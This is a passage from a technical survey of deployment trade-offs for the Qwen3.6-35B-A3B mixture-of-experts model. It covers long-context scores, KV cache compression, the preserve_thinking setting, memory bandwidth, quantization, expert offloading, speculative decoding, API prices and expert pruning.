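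None of these tests goes beyond the native context length. The best evidence for longer texts concerns Qwen3-Next, which has the same native length and the same combination of attention layers. Alibaba Cloud said it had validated that model at up to a million tokens with YaRN. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official*, a collection of published results, lists these RULER scores:

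| Model | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 96.0 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.9 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 89.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

Qwen3-Next scored highest at 128,000 tokens, but its score fell by almost 16 points at one million tokens. The score of the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses full attention in every layer, fell less. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may decline similarly to Qwen3-Next, but it has fewer than half as many parameters and was trained differently, so its scores can't be predicted from these.

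### How far back the fixed-size memory reaches

Gated DeltaNet memory probably holds mostly information about recent text. Li, Lou and Li (2026, *GateSight*) measured how quickly old content fades in Qwen3.8-27B, a later dense model with the same 3:1 pattern. In half of its Gated DeltaNet heads, content loses half its strength within about 24 tokens. Only 293 of the 2,304 heads take 1,000 tokens or more. The slow heads are nearly the same whatever the text, so the model seems to have learned a fixed division between short-term and long-term memory.

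In *FlashQLA*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure to find how much old text their software could safely skip when computing these memories. In 66.9% of the same model's heads, the gates reduce old content to less than 0.005% of its strength within 8,000 tokens. The remaining third retain it for longer. A detail from 100,000 tokens earlier is therefore likely to survive only in the KV cache or in a minority of heads whose memories fade slowly.

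### Shrinking the cache

There are two main ways to make the KV cache smaller. One is to delete the entries for tokens that the model is unlikely to use again. This is difficult when the cache must also be used to answer future questions that aren't yet known.

*GateSight* uses the Gated DeltaNet layers to choose which entries to keep. Li, Lou and Li trained small networks to predict an entry's future usefulness from how strongly those layers write each token into memory and how quickly that memory decays. After the model reads a document, the software scores every entry once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. The table compares GateSight on Qwen3.8-27B with KVzip, an older method in which the model processes the document a second time. SCBench includes several questions about each long context. The RULER texts used here had only about 4,000 tokens.

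| Share of cache kept | RULER, GateSight | RULER, KVzip | SCBench, GateSight | SCBench, KVzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.4 | 97.7 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| 40% | 91.9 | 95.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 |
| 10% | 76.6 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 27.9 |

GateSight is much more accurate when little of the cache remains, though its accuracy still drops sharply. KVzip is more accurate when 40% remains, mainly on tasks where the model must copy the answer word for word. But it is slower. At 256,000 tokens, KVzip's second pass took 100 seconds, compared with 46 seconds to read the document and a quarter of a second for GateSight's scoring.

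The other way is to keep every token but store its keys and values with fewer bits. *Minima-KV* (2026) reduced the cache of Qwen3.6-27B from 64 KiB per token, at two bytes per number, to 18.3 KiB. Accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, fell by 0.8 points at 16,000 tokens and 0.4 at 64,000. The paper states that it hasn't shown the same compression at every length. These losses are much smaller than those from deleting most of the cache, although the two studies used different models and tests.

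The same reduction in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would shrink a full native-length cache from 5.4 GB to about 1.5 GB. For one user, the saving is small compared with the memory the weights need. It matters more on a server that handles many long conversations, because the conversations share the weights but each needs its own cache.

### What preserve_thinking changes

The model has two settings for its reasoning. The first, enable_thinking, switches between thinking and non-thinking mode. On Alibaba's service, Artificial Analysis measured 20.5 seconds before the first token of the answer in thinking mode and 3.2 seconds in non-thinking mode.

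The second setting, preserve_thinking, controls whether the prompt includes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. By default, the software that assembles the prompt keeps all the visible answers but only the reasoning written since the latest user message. With preserve_thinking on, it also includes the older reasoning, provided that the application sends that reasoning back with the rest of the conversation. Alibaba says it gave Qwen3.6 additional training to use this older reasoning.

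The default still keeps an agent's plan available during a single task. If a user asks for a repair and the model then makes 50 tool calls, all the reasoning between those calls comes after the latest user message, so it stays in the prompt. The setting makes a difference once the user replies, because that reasoning then comes before the latest user message. It can also make a difference at every step if a harness sends command results as ordinary user messages.

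### A three-turn example

Suppose a user sends 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. The model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The user replies with 200 tokens, and the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer. The user then sends a third message of 300 tokens.

Servers can reuse stored results from earlier calculations if the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The table shows what the server must do before the model starts writing, but omits a few formatting tokens.

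| Tokens | Default | preserve_thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in turn 2 | 10,700 | 12,700 |
| Reused from the cache | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Newly computed | 700 | 200 |
| Prompt in turn 3 | 11,400 | 14,900 |
| Reused from the cache | 10,700 | 14,600 |
| Newly computed | 700 | 300 |

In turn 2, the default prompt matches the old one only up to where the reasoning began. The server has to process the 500-token answer again because its stored keys and values depend on the 2,000 tokens of reasoning that came before it. The same happens to the second answer in turn 3. With preserve_thinking on, the conversation only grows at the end, so the server processes only the user's new message.

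By turn 3, the preserved conversation is 3,500 tokens longer and takes up about 72 MB more cache. The model also attends to those extra tokens for each new token it processes.

Gated DeltaNet makes dropping reasoning harder. A server can cut off the KV cache after any token, but it can't undo writes to the recurrent memory. To return to the end of the first prompt, it needs a copy of the memory saved at or before that point. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used software that reused text in blocks of 544 tokens for the small hybrid Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 16 for an ordinary transformer. With blocks of 544, the default could reuse only 9,792 of the first 10,000 tokens in turn 2. The block size for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may differ.

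### When keeping the reasoning costs less

Wisznia and colleagues derived a formula for how long keeping a piece of reasoning remains cheaper than dropping it. Keeping it adds a little attention work for every later token, while dropping it means processing the answer again once. The two costs are equal after this many further tokens:

L* = (a / r) × (P* + H + (a + 1) / 2)

Here r is the length of the reasoning, a is the length of the answer and H is the length of the text before them. P* is the context length at which attending to earlier tokens takes as much arithmetic as passing a token through the model's matrices. By the paper's method of counting, which leaves out the output vocabulary table, P* is about 30,000 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For the first turn of the example,

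L* = (500 / 2,000) × (30,000 + 10,000 + 250) ≈ 10,000

Keeping the first block of reasoning therefore saves arithmetic only if the conversation continues for fewer than about 10,000 further tokens. In the dense Qwen3.6-27B, this threshold, P*, is about 124,000 tokens. The threshold is lower in the 35B model because it does so little other arithmetic per token that attention becomes a large share of the total sooner.

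All this assumes that the server reuses the calculations for text the model wrote. Some servers reuse only the prompts. For one call with a 2,000-token block of earlier reasoning, Wisznia and colleagues calculated these costs for Qwen3.6-27B:

| What the server reuses | Keep the reasoning | Drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and generated text | 33.6 trillion operations | 38.6 trillion |
| Prompts only | 149.9 trillion | 38.6 trillion |

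Alibaba's claim that preserve_thinking can make better use of the KV cache is therefore plausible, but only on servers of the first kind. Trimming old reasoning gradually can be the worst choice. In replays of recorded runs, keeping only the latest five blocks of reasoning cost about four times as much as keeping everything, because each deletion forced the server to rebuild the later part of its cache.

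### Does the old reasoning help?

Alibaba Cloud recommends preserve_thinking for agent tasks. According to the model card, this setting can make decisions more consistent and often reduces the total number of tokens, because the model repeats less of its reasoning. Alibaba published no measurements for either claim, and the available experiments used other models.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to the setting in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They ran eight models on tool-use tasks with several user turns, and always kept the reasoning from the current turn. Depending on the model, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns lowered the success rate by as much as 51.3 points or raised it by as much as 3.9. Model size didn't explain the differences, since models with 32 billion parameters covered nearly the whole range. A result for one model therefore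 can't replace a test of another.

Keeping earlier reasoning seems to have a modest effect on similar tasks for Qwen's older models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that it improved Qwen3 models' results by about 2–5%.

The effect of dropping earlier reasoning also depends on the task. Wisznia and colleagues ran agents from the same starting points with and without their earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several paragraphs, dropping the reasoning lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 22.7 points. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the same model succeeded about equally often either way, but dropping the reasoning increased computation by 73%, assuming full cache reuse. That supports Alibaba's efficiency claim, at least for one older model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 ScienceWorld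 tasks without its earlier reasoning but only 3 with it, although the researchers had to use a non-standard prompt format to keep the reasoning. These experiments removed reasoning after every step, whereas Qwen3.6's default normally removes it only after a new user message.

Keeping earlier reasoning helps most when the model answers without reasoning again. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measured how often agents broke a rule they had to follow over many turns. When Qwen3.5-9B answered directly, keeping its earlier reasoning cut violations from about 10 per 100 decisions to about 1. The benefit was much smaller when the model reasoned before each decision. So `preserve_thinking` might help most when an application switches from thinking to non-thinking mode partway through a conversation.

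Keeping old reasoning may worsen results in ordinary conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of goal-directed dialogue, including bargaining and persuading someone to donate. Keeping earlier reasoning improved the average result in bargaining and lowered it in the other three. The model wrote less new reasoning in two of the four settings and more in the other two, so keeping earlier reasoning does not reliably reduce token use.

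### How much context to leave

Preserved reasoning uses context as well as memory. If the model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the reasoning alone nearly fills the native context of 262,144 tokens after 32 turns. By default, the context would contain only the latest turn's reasoning.

Even without preserve_thinking, the model needs a long context for reasoning. Alibaba recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions and 81,920 for very hard problems in mathematics and programming, and the input has to fit in the same context. People who run out of memory can lower the context limit, but Alibaba advises keeping at least 128,000 tokens "to preserve thinking capabilities". Lowering it from 262,144 tokens to 131,072 saves only about 2.7 GB of cache per conversation, so there is often little reason to do so on a machine with one user.

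## Memory and speed when the model is run

For a single user, the weights take up far more memory than the KV cache, and the time it takes to read them largely determines how fast the model generates text.

### Why reading weights takes so long

A graphics card stores the weights in its memory and has to move them to its processors to calculate with them. The amount of data it can move per second is its bandwidth. To write one token, the card reads every active parameter and does only one multiplication and one addition with each. It has to read the weights again for the next token because the small, fast memory next to the processors can't hold them all. The processors therefore spend most of their time waiting for data.

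An RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes. In tests reported in InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, the card read a 512-token prompt at 5,891 tokens per second but wrote only 173 tokens per second, although the arithmetic per token is about the same. The whole prompt is available in advance, so the card can use each weight it reads for many tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the card must generate them one at a time.

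### A calculation for the RTX 3090

The upper limit on a single user's speed is

tokens per second = bandwidth / bytes read per token

The RTX 3090 can read 936 GB per second from its memory. InsiderLLM used a compressed file of 22.13 GB, or about 0.64 bytes for each of the 34.66 billion parameters. At that compression, the 2.95 billion active parameters read for each token take up about 1.9 GB, which limits the model to about 500 tokens per second. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, compressed equally, would have to read 17.2 GB per token and could generate at most 54 tokens per second. A dense model with 31 billion parameters could generate at most 47.

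The measured speed is about a third of the calculated limit. Part of the gap is probably because compressed files often keep attention and other constantly used parts of the model at higher precision. If those parts took one byte per parameter, the limit would be about 370 tokens per second.

Large cards also process small matrices inefficiently. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100, a data-centre card. The expert calculations reached 45–49% of the card's peak bandwidth, and the attention calculations reached 22–25%. On the newer and faster B200, both reached 12–15%, probably because most of the time went to fixed overhead, such as starting each small calculation.

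Dense models come closer to the speed that memory bandwidth allows. The blog post *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* compared two heavily compressed Qwen3.6 models on a card with a bandwidth of 448 GB per second. The dense 27B model generated 31 tokens per second, about 75% of its calculated limit, while the sparse 35B model generated 98, about 24% of its limit. The sparse model was only 3.2 times as fast, although it reads about a tenth as much data per token.

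### Many users at once

A server can process one token for each of several users in a single pass, a technique called batching. A dense model reads the same weights however many users share the pass, but a sparse model reads every expert chosen for any of the tokens. The table estimates the time per pass on the RTX 3090 at the compression used above. The estimates assume that the router chooses experts uniformly and independently, and that the card does 35 trillion operations per second, the rate implied by InsiderLLM's prompt test. They leave out fixed overhead and the users' KV caches.

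| Tokens per pass | Experts read per layer | 35B sparse: reading | 35B sparse: arithmetic | 27B dense: reading | 27B dense: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 ms | 0.2 ms | 18 ms | 2 ms |
| 8 | 57 | 6 ms | 1 ms | 18 ms | 12 ms |
| 32 | 163 | 15 ms | 5 ms | 18 ms | 50 ms |
| 128 | 252 | 23 ms | 22 ms | 18 ms | 199 ms |

The card can read weights and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. With one user, the sparse model is about nine times as fast as the dense one. With eight, its advantage falls to about three times because each pass must read many more experts. At 128 tokens per pass, the sparse model reads more weights than the dense model, but arithmetic limits the dense model's speed at that size, and the sparse model does only about a ninth as much arithmetic. The sparse model's advantage is therefore smallest with a moderate number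 of users. Data-centre cards have more arithmetic capacity relative to their bandwidth, so on them the advantage recovers only with larger batches.

Independent routing is a reasonable assumption for tokens from different users. Ranjan and colleagues recorded how often Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same expert layout, uses each expert. Four independent tokens would need 30.5 different experts per layer on average if all experts were used equally often, and 29.5 at the measured frequencies.

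The sparse 35B model is clearly faster than the 27B model on servers. Unsloth compared its own 4-bit versions of the two Qwen3.6 models, apparently on a single B200. The 35B model generated 295 tokens per second and the 27B model 126. With 128 requests at once, their total output was 15,636 and 6,863 tokens per second, so the ratio stayed at about 2.3. With NVIDIA's versions and different software, the 35B model's total output was 3.6 times the 27B model's, so the choice of software matters a lot.

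Batching also spreads fixed overhead over more users. With NVIDIA's 4-bit version, the Hugging Face user kyaky measured 224 tokens per second for one request and a total of 1,646 for 16 requests at once. Total output was 7.4 times as high, although the number of experts needed per layer would rise from 8 to about 102 if requests were routed independently.

At 131,072 tokens of context, each user's 2.7 GB KV cache is larger than the weights that the RTX 3090 reads for one token. *Jet-QSparse* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data read from the cache by storing it in four bits and reading only the most relevant blocks of values. With this method, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated text 1.87 times as fast for 32 users at that context length on a GB300, a newer data-centre card.

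### Storage at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Quantization stores parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory and reduces the data the card has to read. The sizes below cover about 36 billion parameters, including the vision encoder and the multi-token prediction module.

| Bits per parameter | Calculated size | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (BF16) | 72 GB | 72 GB |
| 8 (FP8) | 36 GB | slightly more |
| 4 (such as NVFP4) | 18 GB | about 22–25 GB |

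Four-bit files are larger than calculated because they also store scales and keep some parts at higher precision. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, divides the weights into blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale. Each weight can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or their negatives, multiplied by that scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.055 is 2.75 times the scale, which rounds to 3, so the file stores it as 0.06. The shared scales raise the average to 4.5 bits per weight.

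### Effect on accuracy

Unsloth tested the original model, an FP8 version and three NVFP4 versions. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (original precision) | 85.75 | 86.36 | 92.50 |
| FP8 | 85.75 | 86.74 | 93.12 |
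| NVFP4 by NVIDIA | 85.60 | 87.12 | 91.88 |
| NVFP4 by Unsloth, Fast version | 85.58 | 87.75 | 91.67 |
| NVFP4 by Unsloth, standard version | 85.85 | 86.74 | 92.29 |

None of these differences clearly exceeds noise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the scores are consistent with 16 attempts at each, or 480 answers in total. If so, BF16 and Unsloth's Fast version differ by only four answers. GPQA's usual "Diamond" set has 198 questions, so one question is worth half a point. All four compressed versions scored higher than the original on GPQA, but this is much more likely to be chance than a benefit of rounding. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and is the most precise of the three, but its largest difference from BF16 is only 0.17 points. Unsloth publishes two of the compressed versions, so it has an interest in the result.

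Other companies found small losses. In NVIDIA's own results, republished in *NVIDIA Releases Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4* (2026), scores fell from 85.6 to 85.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 89.2 to 88.8 on AIME 2025. NVIDIA's AIME score for the uncompressed model is 3.3 points below Unsloth's, so test conditions mattered more than compression. Red Hat's model card for its own NVFP4 version lists larger drops on tasks closer to agentic coding. Scores fell from 77.3 to 74.7 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 57.8 to 56.1 on BFCL, a test of calling software tools. Red Hat's scores on GPQA and two mathematics tests rose slightly.

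A faulty conversion can harm a model's output far more than rounding does. One user published a "frozen snapshot" of an older Unsloth NVFP4 file after Unsloth replaced it in July 2026. According to the user, the replacement began repeating phrases within a few hundred tokens on two graphics cards. Other users may not have had this problem, since it could depend on the software version as well as the file.

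### Agent tasks

Small losses could matter more for agents, because one mistake can spoil the steps that follow. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it completes about 60% of 50-step tasks. At 1.2%, it completes about 55%. This assumes that the agent never repairs its mistakes, so real losses may be smaller.

In the available tests, 4-bit quantization has little or no effect on scores, but these tests are limited. On τ²-Bench Telecom, in which a model uses tools to handle customer-service problems, NVIDIA's NVFP4 version scored 94.7 and the original 95.5. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three sizes of Qwen3.5 model. The differences ranged from 8.0 points in favor of the 4-bit version to 1.3 points in favor of the 16-bit version, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

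*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 version of a larger sparse model, with 120 billion parameters, kept a median of 99.6% of the original accuracy across 36 benchmarks. NVIDIA gave that model additional training to reduce the accuracy loss, and accuracy on a few tasks could have dropped more than the median suggests.

Tang and colleagues compressed the KV cache of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but not its weights, and ran the model three times on each of the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench. They detected no loss, but noted that their tests could miss small ones. There seems to be no published comparison of this model's 16-bit and 4-bit weights on either benchmark.

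### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

A computer whose graphics card has too little memory for the whole model can keep some experts in ordinary memory, which is cheaper and usually larger but slower. This is called expert offloading. It suits a sparse model because most of the stored parameters belong to experts that a given token doesn't use. The card keeps attention, the routers and the shared experts, which every token uses.

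*Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes two ways to run an expert that is not on the card. The software can copy the expert's weights to the card, or the computer's main processor can do the calculation and send back the result. At 4.5 bits per parameter, eight experts in one layer take 14 MB, while the token's vector takes only about 4 KB. Calculating on the main processor therefore avoids most of the transfer, but that processor is slower and reads the weights from slower memory.

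Software can reduce the delay by choosing carefully which experts stay on the card. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), some programs, including the widely used llama.cpp, fix the choice before they start, while others change it as they run. One system, Fiddler, first records which experts a sample of text uses most, then keeps those on the card.

The table shows measured speeds for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on consumer cards. The RTX 5080 test used a very long context, while the other tests used a short or empty one, so the speeds aren't a fair comparison of the cards.

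| Graphics card | Weights | Where the experts were | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | about 4 bits | all on the card | 173 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | about 3 bits | all on the card | 98 |
| RTX 5080, 16 GB | about 4 bits | presumably partly in ordinary memory | 56 (at 128K context) |
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | about 4 bits | 24 of 40 layers' experts in ordinary memory | 39 |

Techyon summarised the RTX 5080 test, and InsiderLLM ran the RTX 3060 one. Even 39 tokens per second is faster than most people read. A dense 27B model on the same 12 GB card would have to read several gigabytes from system RAM for every token, so it would probably be much slower.

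Offloading slows prompt processing more than writing. InsiderLLM tested the successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on the RTX 3090 with all its experts in ordinary memory. This reduced use of the card's memory from 22.3 to 3.5 GiB. Writing slowed from 127 to 42 tokens per second, and prompt processing slowed from 4,614 to 610. The slower prompt processing may matter more for a coding agent, which often has to read long files.

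Very old hardware can also run a model of this kind. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) reports 116 milliseconds per token, or 8.6 tokens per second. The CPU generated the text because the old GPU would have slowed generation down.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Since a single user leaves most of the card's arithmetic capacity idle, software can use it to check several guessed tokens at once. This is called speculative decoding. The guesses can come from a small separate model, from repeated phrases in the text, or from the multi-token prediction (MTP) module that Alibaba trained as part of Qwen3.6. With MTP, it works as follows:

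1. The MTP module guesses the next few tokens, using the main model's internal vectors.
2. The main model processes the latest token and all the guesses in one pass, which gives its own prediction after each of them.
3. The software accepts the guesses in order until the first one that the main model rejects, and discards the rest.
4. The main model's own prediction supplies the next token, so even a pass with no correct guess produces one.

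Suppose the model is writing "return a + b" and has just written "return". The module predicts "a", "+" and "c". The main model predicts the same first two tokens but "b" instead of "c", so one pass produces the three tokens "a", "+" and "b". The method changes the speed without lowering output quality, because the main model checks all of the module's predictions.

If each guess has the same chance a of being accepted after the previous ones, and the module makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

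tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With three guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95. The model doesn't write 2.95 times as fast, because making and checking the guesses takes time. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with three guesses on two H100s, Ranjan and colleagues found a target efficiency of 0.546. This is the speedup divided by the average number of tokens per pass, so multiplying it by the tokens per pass gives the speedup:

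| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 2.18 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 1.88 |

With this overhead, speculative decoding slows the model down if fewer than about half of the guesses succeed. Qwen's MTP modules can achieve a much higher success rate. *Qwen3.6 27B MTP MLX 4bit*, a page for a compressed version of the dense model's module, reports that the main model accepted 93.5% of guesses, for an average of 2.86 tokens per pass.

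### Why a sparse model gains less

A dense model reads the same weights to check four guessed tokens as to write one. In a sparse model, the router may send each guessed token to different experts, and the card has to read those experts' weights too. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) identifies these extra reads as a reason sparse models speed up less.

Ranjan and colleagues found that two adjacent tokens in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B share about a third of their experts. Four consecutive tokens use 21.9 different experts per layer on average, compared with 30.5 under uniform, independent routing. By the parameter counts given earlier, the card still has to read about 60% more weights for four tokens than for one. The MTP module's own calculations add further work.

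Not all software benefits from the overlap. In *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Lan (2026) found that two programs for running models, llama.cpp and MLX-LM, request an expert's weights again for each token that uses it when checking a few tokens. Lan changed the software to request each expert only once, but the new routines moved data more slowly. They became faster than the original ones only at five to eight tokens per pass, or not at all. In one test with a separate guessing model on an Apple computer, ordinary decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts.

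The Gated DeltaNet layers add another difficulty because the software has to restore an earlier copy of their memory after a rejected guess. The write-up of the RTX 5060 Ti tests attributes the failure of other guessing methods to this hybrid design.

### Measured gains and losses

Unsloth claims that MTP makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B about 1.5 to 2 times as fast. An independent result from the same RTX 5060 Ti is close to the lower end of that range. *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE* reports a peak of 144 tokens per second, about 47% more than the 98 its author had measured without MTP. The author used a different version of the software for the test with MTP, so MTP may not account for the whole gain.

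Other users found no gain:

- HackMD's *Tested every llama.cpp speculative-decode mode on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B + RTX 3090* covers 19 configurations that took guesses from repeated text or a separate small model. None was faster than ordinary decoding. The test didn't include MTP.
- In the RTX 5080 test that Techyon summarised, MTP made the model 23% slower, and at a context of 128K tokens it made no difference.
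- InsiderLLM found that Qwen4-35B-A3B ran at 82–98% of its normal speed with MTP on the RTX 3090.

Limited memory may explain some of these results. The MTP module takes up 1.5 GiB even at four bits, according to *MTP-Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a page that offers it as a separate file. On a 16 GB card, it can push more experts into ordinary memory. Wrong guesses also waste more time when experts are offloaded, because the computer has to load or run the experts for those guesses before it can reject them, as *SpecFit* (2026) points out.

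MTP speeds up the dense model more reliably. A post on DEV Community reports that it made Qwen3.6-27B 39–63% faster on a 16 GB card. With MTP on an RTX 6000, Unsloth reports 160 tokens per second for the 27B model and 240 for the 35B model, which makes the 35B model only 1.5 times as fast.

Sparse models can still gain a great deal on suitable hardware. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100, storing the weights in FP8 rather than BF16 raised target efficiency from 0.63 to 0.82. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* found that MTP more than doubled the output of each H100 when every user received 133 tokens per second. Without MTP, each GPU can serve fewer users at that speed. When only total output matters, MTP can be a disadvantage, and Unsloth warns that it slightly lowers the 35B model's throughput.

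### Hosted prices

People who don't want to run the model themselves can pay for it by the token. On November 16, 2026, ModelIndex's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* listed 14 offers, including these:

| Provider | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeIntellect | $0.018 | $0.167 | 45 |
| DeepInfra (standard) | $0.10 | $0.95 | 219 |
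| Venice | $0.10 | $1.00 | 221 |
| SiliconFlow | $0.24 | $1.80 | 78 |
| CloudGPU | $0.338 | $2.02 | not measured |

Six of the 14 offers charged $0.10 for input and between $0.89 and $1.00 for output. At DeepInfra's standard price, an agent task with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost about 15 cents. The same task would cost less than 3 cents with the cheapest offer, which was also the slowest of those ModelIndex measured. Prices change quickly. PrimeIntellect's input price fell from $0.026 to $0.018 on the day of the listing, after several increases earlier that week.

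Ten of the offers used FP8, one used a 4-bit format, and the other three had no stated precision. A hosted copy may therefore differ slightly from the 16-bit weights Alibaba published.

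## What happens when experts are removed or skipped

Researchers have tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs all 256 routed experts in each layer and all eight that the router picks for each token. On most short tests, the model loses little when a good method removes a quarter of the routed experts' parameters or skips a fifth of the chosen experts. Larger cuts can destroy one ability while leaving another almost intact.

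There are three ways to cut:

- Expert pruning deletes whole experts and their rows in the router. Each token still uses eight experts, so this saves memory but almost no computation.
- Channel pruning deletes individual neurons inside the experts. Removing a neuron means removing one row of G, one row of U and one column of D, which saves memory and some computation.
- Expert skipping keeps all the weights but runs fewer than eight experts for some tokens. It saves computation but no memory.

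Deleting half the routed experts, or half their neurons, removes 16.1 billion of the language model's 34.7 billion parameters. Skipping half the experts chosen for each token reduces the active parameters by only 17%, by the earlier count.

### How the methods decide what to drop

REAP, a common method of expert pruning, runs sample text (calibration text) through the model and gives each expert a score:

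score = average of w × ‖E(x)‖ over the tokens the router sent to that expert

Here w is the routing weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. In each layer, REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores. Because the score is an average, an expert that handled 100 tokens with an average contribution of 0.5 outranks one that handled 10,000 tokens with an average of 0.2. After pruning, the router chooses the eight remaining experts with the highest router scores for each token.

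Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Units, Flat Decisions*, proposed a method of channel pruning called UC-RAMP. For each kind of calibration text, it scores every neuron:

importance = (0.1 × sum of (w × a)² + 0.9 × largest (w × a)²) × ‖d‖²

As in the importance score of Zhou and colleagues described earlier, a is the neuron's value and ‖d‖ is the length of its column in D, here after a rescaling. The second term protects neurons that are rarely active but occasionally matter a lot. UC-RAMP averages the scores over four kinds of text, with 90% of the weight on general text and the rest on two kinds of mathematics and on code. It then works in two stages:

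1. It decides how many neurons each expert keeps, favouring experts that are especially important for one kind of text.
2. In each expert, it swaps at most one kept neuron for a deleted one if that lowers the estimated error. This estimate takes into account that some neurons tend to be active together.

*ACE* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for skipping experts. Before the model runs, ACE estimates each expert's strength in two ways: from the sizes of the expert's matrices, and by measuring its output for an input that points in the direction its router row favours. For each token, ACE multiplies the eight routing weights by each set of estimates and converts the results to shares that sum to one. It skips an expert only if both estimates put its share below a threshold, and it always keeps the expert with the highest routing weight.

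Suppose all experts are equally strong and the eight shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.09, 0.07, 0.055 and 0.045. With a threshold of 0.06, ACE skips the last two and divides the other weights by 0.90, so that they sum to one again. The effect on the routed output is

change = α × (average output of kept experts − average output of skipped experts)

where α is the total weight of the skipped experts, here 0.10, and both averages use the routing weights. Skipping therefore does little harm when the skipped experts have low weights or produce outputs similar to the others'. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thresholds between 0.058 and 0.068, depending on the text, skipped 10% of the chosen experts.

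### Half the experts removed for coding

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) used REAP to turn Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a smaller model for coding. About 70% of the calibration text was code, tool calls and records of coding agents at work, and the rest was general conversation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with thinking mode off, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems.

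| Experts kept per layer | Total parameters (billions) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 36.0 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 192 | 27.0 | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 128 | 19.0 | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| 96 | 15.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 5.9 | 31.0 |
| 64 | 10.9 | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.5 | 30.9 |

Removing a quarter of the experts made no detectable difference on either coding test. With half removed, the HumanEval+ score was still unchanged, but the MBPP+ score fell by 4.5 points, which was statistically significant. Most of the damage was outside coding, where perplexity more than doubled.

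Even pruning the model to 64 experts per layer hardly changed its perplexity on code, but its HumanEval+ score fell by 10 points. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in existing code, is therefore a poor test of whether a pruned model can write working code.

Pruning was also rarely the best way to save memory. Jha found that quantizing the full model was never worse than pruning it to the same size, as long as the memory budget allowed at least three bits per weight. Pruning helped only when the alternative was quantizing to about two bits, and that advantage disappeared when each model got its failed test results and a second attempt.

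### Multiple choice survives while code collapses

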